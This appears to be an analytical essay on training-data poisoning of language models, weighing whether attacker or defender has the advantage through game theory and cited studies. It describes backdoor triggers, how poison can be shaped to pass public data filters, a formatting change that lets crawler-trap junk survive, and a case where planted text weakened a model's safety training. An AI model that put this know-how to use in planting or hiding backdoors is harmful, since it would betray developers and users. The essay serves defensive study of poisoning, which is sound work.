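# Training data poisoning: does the attacker or the defender have the advantage?

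## The claim that poisoning favors the defender

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first attacks targeted software that generated signatures for recognizing computer worms, in 2006, and a spam filter, in 2008. Large language models have made the subject more pressing because their developers train them on enormous amounts of text that strangers wrote and no one has read through.

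Researchers disagree about whether data poisoning favors the attacker or the defender (whoever trains or deploys the model). The more common view is that it favors the attacker, because a small amount of poisoned data is easy to plant and hard to find. Others argue that it favors the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned data before the defender looks for it.

### How text reaches a model

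A developer first collects text, mostly by copying public web pages in bulk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes personal websites and blog posts among its sources, so anyone with a blog can write something that may be used to train a model. Software then removes duplicates, spam and other unwanted text. In pretraining, the model picks up language, facts and habits by learning to predict the next piece of text across everything that remains. In post-training, it learns from much smaller sets of examples and human judgments to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The developer then tests the model and releases it.

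A poisoned item is any document, example or label that an attacker has deliberately slipped into this stream, at either stage of training. Its effect may be visible all the time or only in the presence of a particular cue. In the second case, the hidden behavior is called a backdoor and the cue is its trigger. A trigger can be an odd phrase in a user's request or a situation the model recognizes. Without the trigger the model acts normally, so ordinary testing can miss a backdoor, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The backdoor they studied most closely was a crude one that made the model switch from coherent text to gibberish when it met the trigger.

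### Attackers and their aims

How much an attacker can do depends first on access. An outsider can publish web pages or edit wikis but cannot control whether a crawler copies them or a filter removes them. Some outsiders are activists who want to make chatbots useless, as TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports. Another is the Russian-linked Pravda Network. Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes how the network places manipulated content in open sources such as Wikipedia's language editions, where crawlers may later pick it up.

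A supplier provides something the developer builds on, such as a dataset, a batch of labeled examples or a trained model. Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run malicious code. A supplier doesn't have to rely on a web crawler to collect the poisoned material, because the developer has requested it. A company that adopts someone else's checkpoint often cannot see the training data, so it can inspect only the model. Souly and colleagues add that contractors often gather the examples for post-training and that an attacker could infiltrate them, though they note that researchers have studied how practical this is less than they have studied the practicality of poisoning the web.

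An insider at the developer may know what the filter looks for and may be able to add data after it has run. They may also be able to alter the training code, which NIST lists separately from control over data. Very little of the argument about who inspects what, and when, applies to someone who helps run the inspection.

How easily poisoning can be detected also depends on what the attacker wants. Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything, which is hard to hide because developers constantly measure their models' abilities. Others want a backdoor, which is invisible until someone supplies its trigger. An attacker may also want a lasting bias or loyalty that needs no trigger, so that the model slightly favors one company's products or one government's account of a war, or serves some party's interests while appearing to serve the user's. Developers then have no trigger to search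 for, and although the model shows the behavior in ordinary use, a small slant looks much like the slants in any large body of human text. Poisoning can also affect medical decisions. Hershkovitz cites research on the blood thinner warfarin in which small, targeted changes to medical data misdirected clinical models.

### Anthropic's argument

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. Publishing this result could encourage attackers. Anthropic defended the decision to publish partly by arguing that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker chooses the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the dataset and the model trained on it. The paper's ethics statement gives the same reason.

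Once a crawler has copied a page, the attacker cannot revise that copy. The defender can search it with methods that did not exist when the attacker wrote it. The defender can also train a model on the data, question the model, re-examine the data if a new suspicion arises, and train again. The attacker has to evade all of these checks with what they chose to write at the start.

In attacks on finished models, unlike in poisoning, the developer has to commit to a defense first, and attackers can then try whatever they like. These attacks include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material, such as a web page, that the model reads while working for a user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers who adapted to each defense broke through 12 recent ones, most of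 them more than 90% of the time. If moving last helps attackers that much, it should also give some help to a defender against poisoning. But a jailbreaker learns at once whether an attempt has worked, whereas a defender who searches a dataset and finds nothing cannot tell whether the dataset is clean or the search failed.

The argument also supports publishing attacks better than it supports the word "favored". If poison is already in a dataset, news that the attack is easy to carry out helps only the defender, because only the defender can still act on it. Even then, the defender may still fail to find the poison. If the poison hasn't been planted yet, attackers can use the news too.

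Anthropic also argued that attackers were held back mainly by the difficulty of getting their material into a training set at all, and less by the exact number of documents needed. It said that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make that page longer. This argument seems right about some outsiders, but it is hard to reconcile with an earlier remark in the same post that needing only 250 documents makes the attack "far more accessible". It also hardly applies to suppliers and insiders, who already have access. Even outsiders may have more access than the argument suggests. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used pretraining dataset.

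Poison also has to survive post-training and any defenses aimed at it. In 2025 it was unclear whether it could. Souly and colleagues had not tested whether their backdoors would last through realistic post-training, and they called earlier findings inconclusive. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) reported backdoors that did last. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned and entirely clean post-training, the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise. These models are small by current standards, and 0.1% of a modern training set is a great deal of text. But the success rate rose with model size, and the attack sometimes worked with a far smaller share of poisoned data. Defenders can no longer assume that ordinary post-training will remove poison.

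### The opposing view

Most people who write about poisoning tend to think it favors the attacker. Hershkovitz holds that adversaries can often cause harm with few resources, while defenders need many resources to detect, verify and repair the damage. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, warns business readers that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a large language model. The defender has to check all the training data, even though the attacker needs to corrupt only a small part of it.

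The same worry appears in the paper behind Anthropic's claim. Souly and colleagues observe that as training sets grow, the places where an attacker could insert poisoned text multiply in proportion, while the amount the attacker needs stays nearly constant. They conclude that attacks get easier with scale. This is consistent with the same researchers' argument about timing, because a defender with plenty of time can still have too much text to search.

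Saying that the defender must check everything somewhat overstates the burden. Software can quickly screen every document and pass on only the doubtful ones for closer inspection. If the attack needs some minimum number of poisoned items to work, the defender only has to remove enough of them to leave fewer than that number. How much these two facts help depends on how good the filters are and how much clean data they discard by mistake.

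### What it means for one side to dominate

The terms "offense-favored" and "defense-favored" come from the study of war, where scholars speak of an offense-defense balance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this balance as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders, without specifying the kind of advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) reports that the foundational 1978 article on the subject defined the advantage in two ways: how much a unit of spending on attack achieves against a unit of spending on defense, and how much a side gains by moving first. Most later work considers only spending, and Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that the order of moves should have a separate name.

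This matters because Anthropic infers from the order of moves that the defender has the advantage. That inference needs further argument, since moving second may be a real advantage and still be too small to make up for a search that takes a thousand times the resources of the attack.

Garfinkel and Dafoe make the spending question precise. Let *A* be the attacker's investment, *D* the defender's investment, and *F*(*A*, *D*) the attacker's expected success. One can fix a level of success and compare *D* with the smallest *A* that reaches it. For example, if an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defense that cost $1 million, the defense is doing well. One can also fix the ratio of the two budgets and ask how successful the attacker will be. Either answer may change as both budgets grow, and the paper is mainly about how these answers change.

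Its model of software flaws shows the pattern. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, and each side finds them at random, one per unit of effort. The attacker profits only from flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws, as long as neither side's effort exceeds *N*, is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If there are ten flaws and each side spends one unit of effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. That number rises to 2.5 when each side spends five units, and falls to zero at ten units because the defender has found every flaw. Increasing both budgets therefore helps the attacker at first, while there are gaps to exploit, but helps the defender once the defense covers nearly the whole attack surface.

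The result depends on the attack surface staying the same size. If the number of flaws rises to 100 and each side still spends ten units of effort, the same formula gives the attacker nine usable flaws instead of none. The formula does not apply directly to poisoning, because the two sides are not racing to find the same flaws, but the condition about size plausibly does. If a developer doubles the inspection budget while the training set grows tenfold, a smaller share of the data gets inspected than before.

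The balance also depends on how much each side values the outcome. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, defines it as the benefit of offense minus its cost, relative to the benefit of defense minus its cost. Her example is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran, and it set the nuclear program back by less than three months. But both sides valued the nuclear program at so much more than these costs that a determined attacker might pay them anyway. Slayton concludes that a balance can only be assessed for specific operations between specific adversaries. A single verdict on poisoning is therefore probably too coarse. The defender could easily have the advantage over an activist who wants to make a chatbot worse but not over an insider who wants to give it a secret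 loyalty, or the reverse.

Some doubt that the question is worth asking. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that "offense-defense balance" can refer to damage, vulnerability, difficulty or efficiency, among other things, and argues that the task is to push the balance toward defense wherever it now stands. That is fair advice for engineers, but Anthropic used its view of the balance to help decide whether to publish an attack, and developers need some view of it to decide how much unvetted text to train on.

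A workable test, based on the spending definition, is whether attackers usually get the behavior they planted into a released model when both sides have comparable spending and skill. If they do, poisoning is offense dominant. It is defense dominant if defenders usually remove the poison or catch the model before release, and still end up with a model worth releasing. That last condition is needed because defenders could stop every attack by throwing away all the data. The answer may depend on the attacker and their goal, and it may change as datasets and budgets grow.

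The claim assumes that attackers and defenders spend comparable amounts, but real defenders may spend less. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that in ordinary cybersecurity, an attacker who invests something will have the advantage over a defender who invests nothing, whatever the theory predicts. Anthropic's argument rests on what a defender can inspect after the attacker has acted, so it helps only developers who actually carry out the inspection.

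## What moving second is worth

Suppose an attacker can write poison in two styles, A and B. The defender has a detector for each style but can run only one. The attack succeeds 10% of the time against the matching detector and 90% of the time against the other.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Style A | 10% | 90% |
| Style B | 90% | 10% |

In practice, developers can run more than one detector. But each one uses computing time and throws away some clean data, so developers eventually have to choose what to look for.

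If the defender picks a detector and the attacker finds out which, the attacker writes in the other style and succeeds 90% of the time. If the attacker picks a style and the defender finds out which, the defender runs the matching detector and the attacker succeeds 10% of the time. Each side would therefore prefer the other to go first. This is the intuition behind Anthropic's argument, and it holds in any game where whatever one player gains, the other loses.

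### Why the last mover never does worse

Let *P*(*s*, *d*) be the chance that poison in style *s* succeeds against detector *d*. An attacker who goes first has to expect the best possible reply to any style, and so picks the style that does best against its own worst detector. When the attacker goes last, it is the defender who has to expect the best possible reply, and who picks the detector that limits the damage. The attacker's results in these two situations are the two sides of an inequality:

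max over *s* of [min over *d* of *P*(*s*, *d*)] ≤ min over *d* of [max over *s* of *P*(*s*, *d*)]

An attacker does at least as well going last as going first. Let *m* be the chance that the attacker's best opening style beats the defender's best opening detector. A defender replying to that style can use that detector or a better one, so an attacker who goes first succeeds with probability at most *m*. An attacker replying to that detector can use that style or a better one, so an attacker who goes last succeeds with probability at least *m*. In the example, the attacker's chance is 10% going first and 90% going last.

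The advantage of going last can be much smaller than that. Suppose the defender acquires a third detector, a generalist that limits the attacker to a 20% success rate with either style. A defender who has to go first will choose the generalist, and the attacker will succeed 20% of the time instead of 90%. A defender who goes last will still use the specialist and hold the attacker to 10%. The generalist therefore reduces the advantage of going last from 80 percentage points to 10. So Anthropic's point about timing matters most to defenders whose tools each work well against one kind of poison and badly against the rest.

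### Secret coin tosses

So far both players have made a single fixed choice, which game theorists call a pure strategy. A player can also choose at random with set probabilities, which is a mixed strategy. Suppose the defender has only the two specialist detectors, tosses a fair coin to pick one and keeps the result secret. The attacker may know all about the coin. It doesn't help, because either style will meet the matching detector half the time, and the attack succeeds with probability

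0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 50%

The attacker can also toss a coin to choose between the styles, which gives a 50% success rate whichever detector the defender runs. Since the defender can hold the attacker to 50% by randomizing too, the success rate is now 50% whichever side moves first.

The defender has to choose the right probabilities, though. If the defender uses detector A 60% of the time and the attacker knows this, the attacker will write in style B and succeed 58% of the time.

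John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this always works when two players with strictly opposed interests each have a finite list of options. By his minimax theorem, the two sides of the inequality are equal once both players may use mixed strategies, and their common value, 50% here, is called the value of the game. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates the theorem with rock-paper-scissors. A player who is about to play rock should not let the opponent know, but can safely reveal a plan to play each option a third of the time.

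The theorem depends on the result of the toss staying hidden. If the attacker sees how the defender's coin landed, the success rate goes back up to 90%. If the defender sees how the attacker's coin landed, it drops to 10%.

None of these numbers depends on when each side acts. Suppose a developer announces that it will always run detector A. The attacker then writes the poison in style B and posts it online, and the developer runs detector A a year later. The developer has acted second but still loses 90% of the time, because it chose its detector first and the attacker knew the choice.

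### Leaders who gain by going first

A large literature on security uses Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds to it. In this literature, the defender is the leader and benefits from moving first, which seems to contradict Anthropic's claim.

Conitzer uses a small game to show how a leader can gain. The leader chooses a row and the follower chooses a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

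| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at once, the leader should play Up, which gives a payoff one higher than Down whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and plays Left, so both players get 1.

If the leader instead commits to Down and the follower sees it, the follower prefers Right, which gives the follower 1 instead of 0, and the leader gets 2. A non-binding promise to play Down would not work. If the follower believed it and played Right, the leader would want to switch to Up to get 3, and a sensible follower would expect this.

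The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy, say Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51. Right then pays the follower 0.51 on average and Left pays 0.49, so the follower still plays Right. The leader's average is

0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49

By moving the odds closer to even, the leader can get as near to 2.5 as they like.

The leader gains here because the two players' interests partly overlap. Neither does worse with Down and Right than with Up and Left, and the commitment draws the follower toward Right. The two-detector game has no outcome that suits both sides, so the leader has no such outcome to steer the follower toward. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game (a pair of strategies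 from which neither player gains by switching alone). When the players' interests are strictly opposed, the leader does exactly as well as in equilibrium, by the minimax theorem.

Conitzer also points out that committing to a mixed strategy is different from tossing a coin and then committing to the result, and the difference matters a great deal for poisoning. Suppose the leader in the small game tosses a fair coin to choose between Up and Down, then publicly commits to the result. If it is Up, the follower answers Left and the leader gets 1. If it is Down, the follower answers Right and the leader gets 2. The leader averages 1.5, which is less than the 2 from committing to Down. The randomness doesn't help the leader because the follower sees the result before acting.

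### Guards at airports

The best-known application is the Stackelberg security game. A defender commits to a randomized allocation of guards or inspections, and an attacker studies it and picks a target. In the version that Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, analyze, the defender has fewer guards than targets, and the plan gives each target a coverage probability *c*, the chance that a guard will be protecting it. Each target also has four payoffs, two for each side, depending on whether a guard is there when the attack comes. If the attacker chooses a given target, the defender can expect

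*c* × (payoff if covered) + (1 − *c*) × (payoff if uncovered)

The attacker's expected payoff has the same form. Covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the two sides' payoffs need not be exact opposites. An attacker might care about publicity while the defender cares about lives.

*Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues) gives an example with two guards and four targets. The attacker most wants to hit the fourth target, which is worth 10 to them if it is unguarded and −5 if it is guarded. The first is worth only 1 if unguarded and −1 if guarded. Under the best plan, the defender guards the four targets with probabilities of one half, one third, one half and two thirds, in that order. These probabilities and payoffs make the attacker's expected gain exactly zero at every target, but the defender loses 0.5 on average if the attacker picks the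 first target and about 4.7 if the attacker picks the fourth. By guarding the first target very slightly less, the defender can make it the attacker's best choice and so direct the attack to where it does the least harm.

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a system of this kind since 2007 to place checkpoints on the roads into the airport and assign bomb-sniffing dogs to terminals. The US Federal Air Marshal Service has used another since 2009 to put armed marshals on flights. The police can commit to probabilities because they patrol every day. Conitzer explains in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) that an attacker can watch for weeks before acting once, so the defender builds a reputation for patrolling with certain frequencies. The attacker learns those frequencies but still doesn't know where the guards will be tomorrow.

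Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in many of these games, the defender's best plan against an attacker who observes the patrols is also an equilibrium plan against one who doesn't, so the defender can patrol the same way in both cases. This holds when a guard who can cover some set of targets can also cover any part of that set. The Los Angeles airport meets this condition. Air marshals don't, because they have to fly complete round trips, although the two plans rarely differed in randomly generated games with a single attack.

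### What a poisoned document gives away

The airport police and the poisoner both move first, but the police commit to probabilities and keep each day's roster secret, while the poisoner commits to particular documents. The poisoner may well have tossed a coin to choose between style A and style B, but the poisoned documents in the dataset are all in the style that came up. This is the situation of Conitzer's leader who tosses a coin and locks in the result. The poisoner has made a pure commitment and already carried it out, so the defender can respond to the actual choice if they can recognize it.

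So the two literatures are consistent. A leader gains by committing to a mixed strategy that steers a follower whose interests partly overlap with the leader's, but loses by letting a determined opponent see a pure choice. A developer could move both first and second, by announcing random spot checks on the contractors who label its data, which might deter a dishonest one, and then reading what the contractors send in.

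Security researchers have studied what happens when the airport loses some of its secrecy. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes a game with two guards and four targets in which the defender's expected payoff is 0 if the attacker can't see the guards. If the attacker can check whether target 1 has a guard before striking, the defender's loss depends on how the patrols were arranged. Under one plan, the guards protect targets 1 and 2 two thirds of the time and targets 3 and 4 the rest of the time. Checking target 1 then tells the attacker where both guards are, and the expected payoff falls to −4/3. A second plan covers each target as often but mixes up the pairs, and the payoff falls only to −8/9. The best plan always guards target 1 and randomizes over the other three, so checking target 1 tells the attacker nothing new, and the payoff is −1/3.

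In poisoning, the attacker is the one with something to hide, but the lesson probably carries over. If an attacker plants hundreds of near-identical documents, a defender who finds one can find the rest, just as someone who sees one guarded target can infer the other when targets are always guarded in the same pairs. An attacker who varies the documents gives away less with each discovery. Committing early is therefore less of a handicap for an attacker who plans for a partial inspection.

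### How well the defender has to see

Between seeing the style perfectly and not seeing it at all, there is a range of cases. Suppose the defender examines the data, forms a view about the style, and is right with probability *q*. They then run the detector that matches their view. The attack's chance of success is

0.1 × *q* + 0.9 × (1 − *q*) = 0.9 − 0.8*q*

The attacker succeeds 10% of the time if *q* is 1, 30% if *q* is 0.75, and 50% if *q* is 0.5. At 0.5 the defender is guessing, so the result is the same as with the secret coin. Delay helps the second mover only if it lets them see more, so a defender who acts years after the attacker but cannot tell the styles apart gains nothing from it.

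*q* can also fall below one half if the attacker is good at making one style look like the other. A defender who trusts a reading that is right 20% of the time will let 74% of attacks through, and would do better to toss the coin.

The formula also assumes that the defender recognizes both styles equally well. Suppose they recognize style A 95% of the time and style B only 55% of the time. The average is 75%, which suggests that the attacker succeeds 30% of the time. But an attacker who knows about the weakness will always use style B and succeed 46% of the time. The defender can limit the damage by relying less on the less reliable reading. If they run detector B on about 29% of the occasions when the data looks like style A, both styles give the attacker a success rate of about 36%, which is still worse for the defender than 30%. The value of moving second depends on how well the defender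 can recognize the kind of poison an informed attacker would choose, and an average over known kinds will usually overstate that ability.

The same reasoning explains why moving last helps jailbreakers so much: the immediate feedback they get puts them close to *q* = 1.

### Commitments seen through noise

Economists have argued for three decades about what happens when the follower observes the leader's move slightly imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a little noise in that observation eliminates the leader's advantage.

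*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) presents a game much like Bagwell's that makes the reasoning easier to follow. Each player has an aggressive move and a moderate one. If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, the leader plays aggressively, the follower does best to go along with it, and the leader earns 4.80. If the players move at the same time, both play moderately and the leader earns 3.20.

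Suppose the follower's signal about the leader's move is wrong 1% of the time, and the follower is certain that the leader will play aggressively. If the signal indicates a different move, the follower will attribute it to noise and respond as if the leader had played aggressively. But a leader who knows this can switch to the moderate move and earn 6.40, so the follower's certainty was mistaken and this is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is the one from the simultaneous game.

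Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this result depends on considering only pure strategies. Bagwell's game also has a mixed-strategy equilibrium, and when the noise is small, its outcome is close to what the leader would get with perfect observation. The leader almost always plays the aggressive move, but the occasional exceptions give the follower a reason to pay attention to the signal. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to any number of players and found that, barring coincidences in the payoffs, at least one outcome of the noise-free game always persists when a little noise is added.

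Huck and Müller had students in Berlin play the game. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders made the aggressive move in the first round and 19 did so in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. As players gained experience, they moved toward the outcome that favors the leader, as van Damme and Hurkens would predict, and away from the one Bagwell predicted. The experiment was small and the game very simple, but the critics seem to me to have the stronger argument.

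This debate is about how much a leader gains from being seen, whereas a poisoner would rather not be seen. In the two-detector game, noise hurts the defender gradually, at the rate the formula gives. But the point about certainty still applies. Suppose attackers are known to favor style A by four to one, and the defender's reading of the data is right 75% of the time. The defender does best to ignore the reading and always run detector A, which holds the attacker to 26%, against 30% for following the reading. Attackers therefore still have a reason to randomize before they commit, because a defender who can predict their choice doesn't need to read the data.

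In *The Fragility of Commitment*, the follower has to pay a small fee to observe the leader's move. In many standard games this also destroys the value of commitment, at least among perfectly rational players, because a follower who is sure what the leader has done won't pay to check. A developer that is sure its data is clean similarly has little reason to spend resources checking it, and attackers benefit from that confidence.

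### Poisoning as a formal game

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, model poisoning as a Stackelberg game and allow either side to lead. Their attacker wants to make an image classifier less accurate across the board. When the attacker leads, the problem has two levels, one inside the other:

- The attacker chooses poison to maximize the trained model's errors on clean data.
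- The defender trains the model to minimize its errors on the training set, poison included.

To choose a poison, the attacker has to work out what model the defender would get by training on it, because the poison's effect depends on that model.

Lu and colleagues ran the game in both orders on a standard set of handwritten digits, with poison equal to 3% of the training data. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three kinds of model lost.

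| Model | Attacker leads | Defender leads |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) | 2.79 | 2.56 |
| Small neural network | 1.50 | 1.06 |
| Convolutional network (designed for images) | 1.11 | 0.47 |

The attack did more damage when the attacker went first, but this is weaker evidence against Anthropic than it looks, because the defender in this game never inspects the data. The defender can only fit a model to whatever data they have, poison included, and the attacker can predict and exploit this. The defender is trying to do well on the training set and the attacker is trying to cause errors elsewhere. Because these goals are not exact opposites, the player who moves first can influence the other's response to its own advantage. When Lu and colleagues made the goals exact opposites, by having the attacker maximize the same training error that the defender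 minimizes, the attack almost stopped working. Logistic regression lost 0.02 points, and the two networks became slightly more accurate.

They also gave the defender a filter called Sever, which removes the training items that influence the model in the most unusual ways. It reduced the damage by about a quarter for logistic regression and by about an eighth for the two networks. Most of the damage remained even though the attacker had not designed the poison with Sever in mind, so a defender who inspects the data with a mediocre tool benefits only modestly from moving second.

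Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study a defender who filters the data but has to choose how strictly without knowing about the attack. The filter discards any data point that lies too far from the center of the data. Poison does more harm the farther out it lies, but a stricter filter discards more genuine data. The attacker doesn't know how strict the filter will be either, so the paper models both sides as choosing at the same time.

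Neither side can easily settle on a fixed choice in this game. If the filter has a known cutoff, the attacker puts the poison just inside it. The defender then wants to tighten the filter slightly, and the attacker moves the poison further in to match. Eventually the filter discards so much good data that the defender would rather loosen it, and the cycle repeats. Ou and Samavi say in their abstract that they prove no equilibrium in pure strategies exists. In the paper's proposition, they say only that one is "very unlikely to exist", because there is a rare exception when two thresholds coincide.

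A mixed-strategy equilibrium does exist, and Ou and Samavi approximated it for a spam classifier trained on a few thousand emails, against an attacker who could manipulate 20% of the training data. Their defender chose at random, with nearly equal probability, between discarding 5.8% and 15.7% of the data, and the resulting model classified 85.6% of emails correctly. When the defender could choose among three levels of strictness, accuracy rose to 86.1%. Both results were better than those of any fixed cutoff they tried against an attacker who knew it, and adding more levels made little further difference.

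This is the secret coin in a more realistic setting, and it is what a defender should do when they cannot see the attacker's choice. But a defender who already holds the data can examine it before deciding how strictly to filter, and neither model accounts for that. In other models, the player who moves second can look before acting. These include facial recognition games, in which a company trains on photos that people have already altered, and a backdoor detection game by Christiano and colleagues, in which the defender tries to recognize the trigger when it arrives.

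## When the defender really moves second

In Anthropic's argument, poisoning has two moves. The attacker plants the poison, and the defender then inspects. Training a model on web data involves many more moves. The table follows a backdoor from the developer's existing filters to the repair of the poisoned model.

| Step | Who acts | What they can know by then |
|---|---|---|
| Set up filters | Developer | Earlier attacks |
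| Post the poison | Attacker | Any filter that is public |
| Collect web pages | Developer or a web archive | The posted pages |
| Filter the collection | Developer | The whole dataset |
| Train the model | Developer | The filtered dataset |
| Audit the model | Developer | The dataset and the model |
| Release the model | Developer | The results of the audit |
| Use the trigger | Attacker | How the released model behaves |
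| Discover the backdoor | Developer or outsiders | Signs of misuse |
| Repair the damage | Developer | The trigger, and perhaps the poison |

Only the developer acts between data collection and release, and the argument that the defender moves second describes this period well. But the developer also acts before the attacker's first move, and the attacker acts again after release.

### Filters that came first

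Many filters for training data are public, because research groups release them along with their datasets. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, assume that an attacker can run these filters before posting anything. They estimated how often text posted in the comment sections of websites would end up in a training set, using simulations so as not to poison real sites. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept the planted comment in 71.9% of those cases, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

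0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues think this is possible with automated posting.

Most of these failures had little to do with the poison. Graf and colleagues found that pages with ordinary comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for poisoned pages. The filters remove pages that look like poor writing or spam, so a developer who runs them after the attacker has posted is not really responding to the attack.

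Filters for code have the same weakness. In January 2026, Futurism reported the launch of Poison Fountain, a project that feeds corrupted material to AI companies' web crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined its output and found fabricated facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the code samples. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public pipeline for selecting training code, compared with 95.0% of real code. The paper also studied crawler traps, which serve endless junk pages to waste a crawler's time. A trivial change in formatting raised the share of this junk that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%. Common Crawl already holds 564 documents from three sites that run such tools, and one page from a crawler trap is in FineWeb, a widely used pretraining dataset.

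A developer who applies a known filter to new pages is in the same position as the one who announced that it would always run detector A. The developer really moves second only if it does something the attacker could not take into account, such as using a secret filter, inventing a new one, or studying the trained model.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend keeping filters secret and dividing knowledge of them among several teams, so that no insider understands the whole system. They call the poisoning of pretraining data by outsiders a "spray and pray" operation, because outsiders cannot tell what will survive the filters. An insider who can read the filters can write poison that gets past them. They concede that dividing the knowledge slows the work and may make the filters worse.

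### The attacker's second turn

Once the model is public, the attacker can try the trigger and learn whether the backdoor survived. If it did not, they can post something different before the developer next collects training data. This feedback comes only once per model, so it is far slower than a jailbreaker's, but a developer who keeps the same filters for several models gives the attacker several tries at getting past them.

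If the backdoor survives, the attacker decides when and against whom to use it. By then the developer has finished its audit and cannot redo it in time to prevent the first use. Banerjee and Aarne report one real case, from 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had placed text in public code repositories, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text. Users could then get around the model's safety training.

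The developer can still respond after release by monitoring use, withdrawing the model and searching the old training data. Each use of a trigger may leave evidence in the developer's logs, so the more often an attacker uses a backdoor, the more likely they are to lose it. But when people run downloaded copies on their own computers, the developer has no logs of that use and cannot withdraw the copies.

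### Photos altered to defeat facial recognition

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest case of a defender who benefits from moving second. The paper studies Fawkes and LowKey, two free tools that people can use to slightly alter their photos before posting them online. The changes are barely visible to a human, but a facial recognition model that trains on the photos learns to associate the person with misleading features. The model should then fail to recognize that person in an ordinary photo, such as one from a security camera.

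Here the person who wants privacy is the attacker, because they plant altered data, and the company that wants to identify them is the defender, so the usual sympathies are reversed.

Researchers had usually treated this as a one-round game. The attacker alters a set of photos, the defender trains a model on them, and the attacker wins if the model misidentifies the person in new, unaltered photos. The alterations must also be small enough to leave the photos usable. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that this overlooks an important fact, which is that people keep posting photos and companies keep collecting them. In their repeated version, the attacker sends new photos in every round, both sides may change their methods between rounds, and the defender may train on everything it has collected so far.

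In the repeated game, the defender can use a strategy called a retroactive defense. Suppose a company collects someone's altered photos in 2021 and learns in 2023 how to train a model that resists the alterations. It can apply the new method to the 2021 photos. If the person switches to a stronger tool in 2023, the company can ignore their new photos and keep using the old ones, because faces change slowly enough that a model trained on photos of someone at 20 can still recognize them at 30. The alterations made in 2021 therefore have to defeat every method invented for years afterward.

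A company can get a resistant model in two ways. It can wait for the field to produce one, without knowing anything about the poisoning tools people use. Or it can adapt by running the public tools itself and training a model to resist them.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both strategies on FaceScrub, a set of more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. They used 70% of the photos for training. In each run, they treated one celebrity as the attacker and altered all of that person's training photos. To identify the celebrity in the remaining, unaltered photos, the model found the most similar face in the training set. The researchers repeated this with 20 different celebrities and averaged the error rates, some of which appear below. WebFace, Celeb1M and CLIP are models that turn a photo into numbers for comparison.

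| Model and photos | Photos misidentified |
|---|---|
| WebFace, no alterations | 8% |
| WebFace, all training photos altered | 55–77%, depending on the tool |
| Celeb1M, all altered with the newer Fawkes | 100% |
| Celeb1M, half altered with the older Fawkes and half with the newer | 6% |
| CLIP adapted to faces, all altered with LowKey | 16% |

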